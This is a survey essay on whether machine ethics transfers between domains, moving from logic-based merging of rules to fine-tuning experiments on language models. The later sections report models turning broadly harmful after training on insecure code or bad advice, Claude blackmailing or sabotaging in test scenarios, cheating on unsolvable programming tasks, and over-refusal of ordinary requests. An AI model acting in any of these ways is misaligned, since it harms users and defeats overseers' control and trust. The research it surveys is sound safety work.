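The weak point is the priority rules, which Liao and colleagues take as given. In the smart speaker's case, they rank the law above the users if there is a critical danger and below them otherwise. An earlier version of the system depended just as heavily on an assumed ranking. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, and ranks legality above responsibility, privacy and the family's autonomy. One way of comparing sets of values then favoured calling the police,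 while another produced a tie between calling and not calling. Many parents would object to the ranking before even considering how to compare sets.

For the running program, somebody would have to decide whether medical rules outrank the rules of sport when a runner might break his leg. Jiminy cannot make that decision, though the hierarchical model might help. If preventing serious injury had nearly the same high weight in twenty domains, that would be some reason to give priority to arguments based on it. Jiminy also assumes that all the parties describe the world with the same features, so the matching must be finished first.

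### Merging rules, and why majorities can contradict themselves

Logicians have a more general method for combining conflicting sets of statements. A merging operator takes several sets, along with constraints that the result must satisfy, and returns one consistent set. *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics* (2018) explains that merging is for sources with no strict precedence among them. This suits domains, since medicine does not generally outrank law. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, review this work and its links with the theory of voting. They had earlier proposed conditions that any reasonable merging operator should meet, two of which are described in *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009). If the sets and the constraints are all consistent together, the result should keep everything, and if two sets disagree, the result should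 not favour either.

The seemingly simpler method of accepting each statement that most domains accept can fail. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied why, in what they call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three domains all accept that a machine should refuse to help somebody with a risky plan if, and only if, the person is not properly informed and the possible harm is serious. The domains have different standards for both conditions. The table shows invented standards applied to the runner, who has read a single reassuring article about stress fractures.

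| Standards from | Is he poorly informed? | Is the harm serious? | Should the program refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance | Yes | No | No |
| Driving | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By medical standards, one article is not enough to be informed, and a broken leg is serious. Financial standards also require more understanding, but they allow people to risk losses they can recover from. By driving standards, a broken leg is serious, but a competent adult who has seen a warning is informed. Only the majority's row is inconsistent, because the majority accepts both conditions for refusing but rejects the refusal.

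A better voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when statements are logically connected in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of views, treat all participants equally, decide every statement by the same method, and still always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments.

One way out is to give up the last of these conditions, take majorities only on the reasons, and derive the verdict from them. The program would then refuse, even though two of the three domains reach the opposite verdict. Taking the majority on the verdict would respect those two domains, but it would leave the program without reasons to apply to the next runner. A general machine ethics has to cover new cases, so it probably needs the reasons more, even though people find it easier to agree on verdicts.

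A merging operator instead finds the consistent answers closest to what all the domains accept. A common method counts how many answers each domain would have to change and adds up the changes. *On Consensus in Belief Merging* uses this method to combine three people's beliefs about the location of a Paris railway station, and notes that it meets all of Konieczny and Pino Pérez's conditions. Only four combinations of answers about the runner are consistent with the shared rule for refusing.

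| Poorly informed, serious harm, refuse | Changes for medicine | Changes for finance | Changes for driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first three combinations tie, so the merged set excludes only the last one. The set is consistent, but it does not settle whether the program should refuse. It does imply that the runner is poorly informed or faces serious harm, or both, so the program has reason to talk to him about the fracture before doing anything else, as a good coach would.

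Adding nursing as a fourth domain, with the same answers as medicine, would break the tie in favour of refusing. The total for refusing would stay at 4, while the next lowest total would rise to 6. But nursing and medicine share so much of their ethics that counting them separately looks like counting one opinion twice. An operator could instead minimise the largest number of changes for any single domain. Adding a copy of medicine would then make no difference, but one domain with eccentric rules could have a lot of influence.

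A railway station has a definite location, so if most witnesses say it is in the north, that is evidence that it is there. It is much less clear whether agreement among professions is evidence of what is right.

### How far to trust the shared part

The shared part cannot settle difficult cases by itself, so it supplies defaults, and the rest comes from verdicts in the new domain. The five professional codes, for example, would support telling the runner the truth about his fracture and not steering him towards a sponsor's shoes, but they would not settle whether to write the plan. Estimates of how much each weight varies help the program detect when its defaults are unreliable, so that it can ask somebody.

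The reply works better for a coaching program than for a rescue robot, which may have no time to ask. Using numbers may also make it harder to see how little the shared core contains, because a formula with two weights gives an answer in every case, even when it leaves out the most important feature.

The objection that domains may share their mistakes seems more serious, because low variation between domains is evidence that a rule will transfer but not that it is right. Around 1900, medicine, law and engineering all largely excluded women. A hierarchical model trained on their rules at the time would have estimated that the exclusion hardly varied between domains, and would have made it a strong default for any new profession.

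*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a similar problem about the work of Kim and colleagues. Weights inferred from people's choices can predict those choices, but the designers of a moral machine presumably also want to know whether its choices are moral. For example, the Moral Machine's characters differ in fitness and social status, and if respondents preferred to save athletes, the model would learn a weight for athletes just as it would for the number of lives.

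Susan Anderson does not want machines to copy ordinary human values, because people often behave unethically. She prefers verdicts from applied ethicists who know the domain. This should remove some mistakes, though ethicists in 1900 shared many of their contemporaries' prejudices. Combining domains can also expose a mistake. Professions that excluded women also claimed to appoint the most capable candidate, so entering cases of well-qualified women would have produced a contradiction. GenEth would still have let an ethicist keep both verdicts by adding the candidate's sex as a feature.

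The available domains may also be a poor sample of the ones a machine will meet. The hierarchical formula assumes that a new domain comes from the same distribution as the old ones. But the domains with written ethics are mostly old professions in which a trained person serves a client, while technology has often just created the domains without rules. For example, users of a companion program may become emotionally dependent on something that is available all night and never gets tired of them. If no earlier domain had a feature for this dependence, the program would in effect give it a weight of zero.

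Designers could choose a wider range of domains, including informal ones such as friendship and sport, which would help. They could also widen the intervals for a domain that looks unusual, so that the first local verdicts count for more. Neither remedy guarantees anything about a domain nobody has imagined yet, but nor does the moral training people receive.

### Predicting the verdicts of a domain left out

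The best way to test this approach is to leave out one domain and try to predict its verdicts. Researchers could collect expert verdicts on cases from ten domains, learn a common core from nine of them, and use it to predict the verdicts in the tenth. They would repeat this with each domain left out in turn.

The percentage of correct predictions would mean little without comparing it to the scores of a crude rule, such as always choosing the action that prevents more harm, and a principle learned from some of the hidden domain's cases and tested on others. Suppose the crude rule gets 70% right, the local principle 90% and the common core 85%. The core would provide three quarters of the local principle's improvement over the crude rule, without using any local cases. If the core got only 71%, there would be little point in calling it a general ethics. It would also be useful to know how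 many local verdicts the program needed to catch up with the local principle.

The people who score the features should not know the verdicts, or they may adjust the scores to fit. If medicine is the tenth domain, nursing should not be among the other nine. The test should also include plenty of cases on which the known domains disagree, because almost any method can predict the verdict when they all agree. Even perfect predictions would show only that the core predicts what experts accept, so they would not answer the objection about shared mistakes.

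Kim and colleagues came close to proposing this test. They had made their predictions within the Moral Machine data and suggested trying the model on dilemmas from other contexts. They wrote that if a machine could learn moral principles in one domain and apply them in others, human-like ethical AI would not need to be domain-specific. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test did not compare domains in this way.

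Suitable cases have been hard to find. Stenseke wrote in 2023 that machine ethics had no benchmarks for comparing systems, either for single domains or in general, and that this severely limited how far results could be generalised. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's 107 scenarios from four professions could now serve as a first set, but withholding one profession for testing would leave only three to learn from.

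A language model would need a different version of the test, because its training data already cover nearly every domain, which makes it very hard to hold one out. The data probably include codes of medical ethics, the rules of the road and a lot of conflicting advice about whether to run on a sore shin.

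## Whether language models carry moral behaviour from one domain to another

Developers first train a language model to predict text of all kinds, so researchers cannot easily keep a domain from it. They can still control what it learns next through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. If the examples come from one domain and the model's conduct changes in others, something has transferred, and comparing the model's conduct before and after fine-tuning shows how much.

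### Bad advice that spreads

The best-known experiments of this kind concern harmful behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model kept writing insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not occur in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the request described as educational.

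The educational version suggests that flawed code alone does not cause the effect. The model's later conduct seems to depend on something like the moral difference between a teacher who helps students by showing them a security flaw and a programmer who slips the same flaw into a customer's website, even though nothing in the training data mentions morality.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tried the same thing with advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 other questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed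 an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Training on wrong advice in any of the eight domains produced broad misconduct to a similar degree, while training on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Ten of the 44 questions were about health, so the copy trained on wrong medical advice was partly answering questions in its own domain, but that cannot explain the results for cars or mathematics.

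Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Rewarding wrong advice was enough to cause it, even though a score conveys much less information than a written answer. They infer that broad misconduct is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

In a later experiment at OpenAI, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to give bad medical advice, and its conduct worsened about as much outside medicine as within it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on two medical tests, and by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27 on three tests of conduct outside medicine.

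The effect is fragile in some conditions. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues built three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Training on any one of them can make a model recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training two small open models on each set, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. Only one of the six resulting models, trained on the financial advice, was significantly misaligned, in about 18% of its answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. A little bad financial advice in a large and varied training set therefore probably won't make a model broadly misaligned.

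These experiments do not show that moral judgment transfers as easily as misconduct does. Bank robbery is wrong in every domain, so a model can recommend it without knowing anything about the ethics of banking. Most of the questions invited answers that would be wrong anywhere, and none tested whether, for example, bad medical training distorts a model's view of what a lawyer may disclose. Spite will make a person behave badly in any job, but a kind person still has to learn each job's rules, such as a defence lawyer's duty not to volunteer her client's secrets.

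### Whether the domains share an internal direction

If bad advice in different domains has the same effect, it might be changing the same thing inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a "direction" is a pattern of change across these numbers. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from each misaligned model by comparing its average activations with those of the model it started from. They then measured how similar the directions were, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Most of the similarities were above 0.8.

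*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also reports that removing the direction from one model's activations reduced its share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. This is strong evidence that the misconduct depended on the direction. But all the models in the study were fine-tuned from a single released model, so the agreement between them might reflect their common origin.

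Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the direction is not shared across every domain. If it were, one correction could improve conduct in all of them, which would help in building a general machine ethics. They trained two open models, Olmo and Qwen, on some of the same data and on some new sets. One new set consisted of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. For others, they rewrote an existing set as computer code while keeping its content.

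| Training data compared | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

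The comparison with unpopular tastes fits a moral interpretation least well. The direction for liking bad recorder music, which harms nobody, is closer to the direction for dangerous medical advice than the direction for the same medical advice written as code is. So the direction seems to depend at least as much on the form of the training data as on what is wrong with it. A model may represent medicine and finance similarly because in both datasets somebody asks for advice and gets it. When Li and colleagues removed the direction for insecure code from the model trained on bad medical advice, its behaviour got worse. Changing only the format of the training data cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

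They propose that misconduct spreads to questions that resemble the training data. To test this, they measured how close 822 questions that could plausibly draw a harmful answer were to the training data in the model's activations before any bad training. After the training, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Another language model scored the harmfulness, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.60), but the pattern held in all 12 combinations of model and training data.

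Wang and colleagues found evidence for a more unified cause, at least in GPT-4o. They searched 2.1 million features of its activations for ones that became stronger after bad training, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned copy they examined, including those trained on code. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misconduct, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed misconduct. Both results could be right, because GPT-4o may have one feature that many kinds of bad training strengthen, while Olmo and Qwen rely on several. A single feature can also have a large effect on misconduct without fully explaining it.

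The results of Li and colleagues suggest some caution in judging which domains are similar when combining their ethics. A philosopher might group medicine with elder care because both deal with dependent people. In a model, medicine might instead be closer to finance and sport, because people ask for advice in all three.

### Good conduct learned from health questions

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good conduct also spreads. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and openness to correction, and 12 domains. They had a language model write conversations that each combined one trait with one domain. In health, for example, truthfulness could mean correcting an unsupported medical claim, and in engineering, planning for things to go wrong could mean installing a risky update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, which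 the researchers used to reward the model they were training with reinforcement learning.

For the strictest test, the researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary training data with conversations about health only, and gave a comparison model the same amount of training without them. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points over all 19. Fourteen gains and one loss were statistically significant. On programming tasks that cannot be completed honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained on conversations from the other domains, leaving out health and science, improved on tests of health advice.

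Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether any training on thoughtful conversations would produce the same gains. They reused the conversations from all 12 domains but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model was not significantly better than the comparison model on any of the tests they examined, so the gains seem to come from the standard they used to judge the answers, not from the topics.

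The model that learned from all 12 domains also refused more often than the comparison model, which can raise its score, but refusals do not explain most of its gains. On the questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It refused 23.9% of the requests in the tests of conduct, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 1.5%. The extra refusals are a real drawback, since a hospital assistant that refuses to discuss a drug may leave a patient worse off.

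This is the best evidence so far that good conduct can transfer between domains, although it comes from a company testing its own models, partly with unreleased tests. The tests outside health mostly looked for conduct that nearly every domain forbids, such as deception, cheating and disobeying legitimate instructions. The result therefore supports the idea that a common core of duties can carry over, but it is not evidence that this core settles cases on which the domains differ.

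Transfer can be too strong. A model that applied medicine's duty to volunteer uncomfortable truths in legal work might score higher on a general test of honesty but be a worse lawyer. A good test of transfer would include cases like this, where the medical rule should not carry over.

Good conduct is also less consistent across tests than the headline results suggest. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of such tests, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.107. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. A model's good performance on one test is therefore only weak evidence that it will do well on another.

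In what may be the most practical result, Jagadeesh and colleagues tested resistance to later harm by giving bad medical training to a model that had already learned the beneficial traits. Its medical scores still fell by 0.31 and 0.21, but its scores on the three tests outside medicine fell by only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16, so more of the damage stayed in medicine. However, the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that any long period of it might have had some of the same effect.

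### Examples, reasons and stated values

GenEth learns from verdicts without reasons, but research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that language models carry more of their moral behaviour from one domain to another if their training includes reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude not to misbehave in fictional scenarios where it acts on its own and can reach a goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

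The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in almost the same situations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. They then had the model write new responses under instructions to consider honesty, rules, its own uncertainty and similar matters, and removed the instructions before training. These responses also avoided the bad action, but more of them explained why. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger version reduced it to about 1%.

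Claude reached about the same rate with much less data from a different kind of situation. In this data, a user faced a moral dilemma, such as a dispute over copyright in AI-generated work, and asked Claude for advice. Claude never had to act by itself. Advising and acting are different roles more than different domains, but a machine that learned ethics from conversations with doctors would have to make this kind of step if it then had to run part of a hospital.

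The experiment doesn't establish that Claude now understands why blackmail is wrong, because the responses with reasons differed from the others in more than their reasons. In the advice set, one step of the preparation had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written values more closely, and when the researchers skipped it, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%. Better writing, more careful choices or a more consistent character might explain part of the gain. The experiment better supports the practical conclusion that a set of correct decisions can be a poor way of teaching a model to make others. Kutasov and colleagues add that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

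Training on text that contains no decisions for the model to copy can also help. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's values and stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AIs earlier, while their models were first learning from general text. This reduced a measure of misconduct from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AIs increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters each, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

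Stated values can also have effects that nobody would guess from their names. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's written values for Claude, trained separate models on one value at a time, and measured how this changed their support for the others. They used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If *a* is a model's average score for supporting a value before training, and *a*′ is its score afterwards, the effect is:

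(*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* if it falls.

Suppose a model's score for supporting privacy is 0.4, and training it on honesty raises the score to 0.7. The effect is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, because the training has closed half of the gap between 0.4 and 1. If the score fell to 0.1 instead, the effect would be −0.3/0.4 = −0.75.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the two values to examples did much better, at 0.45, though still well short of the 0.89 that a perfect measure of similarity could have reached. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which a developer would hardly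 have expected from the two descriptions alone.

These experiments varied values within a model, not domains, but they suggest that shared vocabulary may be a poor guide to whether moral behaviour will carry over between domains. Even if two professional codes both mention "care", training a model on one profession's cases may do little to improve its conduct in the other, or may change something that neither code mentions. Comparing how the model represents cases from the two professions would be a better guide, though still a rough one.

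### Testing moral judgment across domains

None of these studies measured whether one model judges equally well in medicine, law, business and everyday life. Early tests of moral judgment were not designed to measure this. Delphi, a model from 2021, learned to predict people's moral judgments from a large collection of them called the Norm Bank. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small changes in context confused Delphi less than they confused the models in an earlier test called ETHICS, and people often found its answers intuitive. Critics objected that its data represented a narrow range of people, and objected more strongly because its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment when it could only reflect what the people in the data thought.

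*MoReBench* (2025) tests models' moral reasoning rather than their verdicts. It contains 1,000 dilemmas on 16 topics, including healthcare, education, business and personal relationships. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others an AI has to act. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, such as noticing who would be affected or explaining how to trade one consideration against another. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a language model checks whether the reasoning meets it.

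The tested models, which were among the strongest in 2025, each met between 72% and 86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 27% to 65% of the criteria for weighing considerations against each other. If this pattern holds for newer models, they are fairly reliable on what domains agree on and less reliable when duties conflict, which is where domain ethics differ most.

Scores on *MoReBench* correlated only weakly with results on tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference, with all correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. This is only weak evidence that moral reasoning is a separate ability, because the comparison covered few models. Longer reasoning also tends to meet more of the scoring criteria, so some smaller models outscored larger ones from the same family. Correcting for length partly reversed this. Still, a hospital should not assume that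 a model that is good at medicine is also good at medical ethics.

The 16 topics would allow a direct comparison between domains, but the main results combine them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's scenarios from four professions come closer to such a comparison. However, if few of the scenarios depended on how the professions differ, a model could recommend the right actions without knowing those differences.

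Some failures of moral judgment have nothing to do with domains. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. If a model gives different verdicts in a case about a patient and a case about a driver, researchers first have to rule out that it was responding to an upsetting detail in one of them. They could rewrite each case several times, with and without such details, and check that the difference between the domains remains.

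### Two ways to write values for every domain

People already use general-purpose models in every domain, so developers cannot wait for these questions to be settled. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic tries to explain the rules it does include, and wants Claude to understand situations well enough to work out such rules itself and to act well where they fail. The company does not claim to have a fixed set of correct values.

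Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, but the company now thinks that models need to understand the reasons behind them to cope with new situations. It also worries that a narrow rule can teach a broader lesson than its author intended. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when somebody mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help them, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. In the experiments on insecure code, the models also learned something much broader than the task, which makes this worry plausible.

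Anthropic seems to rely on a common core as well. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, says that "there is a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures". Her examples are that people dislike being manipulated, like being respected, and like others to look out for them without being paternalistic. These are easy to accept in any domain, but they don't define what counts as paternalistic.

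OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on who may decide. It sets out rules with examples of good and bad answers, and ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's first, then those of companies that build products on its models, then users'. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents this ranking as a way to handle conflicts between aims such as serving users and preventing serious harm. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue that goal by themselves.

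The approaches differ in emphasis, since Anthropic also keeps a few absolute prohibitions and gives some instructions priority over others, while OpenAI explains many of its rules. But the difference could affect what the hospital assistant does. Suppose the hospital has told the assistant not to use clinic records for staffing, and the ward manager asks it to do so. A chain of command settles this because the hospital outranks the manager, and anybody can check the answer. If the hospital itself had ordered the assistant to use the records, the chain would prevent it only if one of OpenAI's own rules forbade it. A model that relied on judgment might identify the use as wrong in either case, but the hospital would find it harder to predict what the model would do. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make models more predictable.

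Like other procedural rules, the ranking does not cover every case. When the job applicant mentions her insulin, nobody has given an instruction about it, so there is nothing to rank. The assistant's response then depends on any general guidance from its developer and on how well its training carries over to a job interview.

Kutasov and colleagues' experiments support the claim that explanations and descriptions of character improve Claude's conduct in situations it was not trained on. They do not test Anthropic's broader preference for judgment over rules, because rules can also come with reasons. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding beneficial traits made a model comply better with the Model Spec, but this shows the effect of their training, not of the ranking. Neither team trained the same model on both companies' documents. Doing so and then testing the model on cases where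 medicine, law and business require different things would show whether either way of writing values helps a model distinguish the domains.
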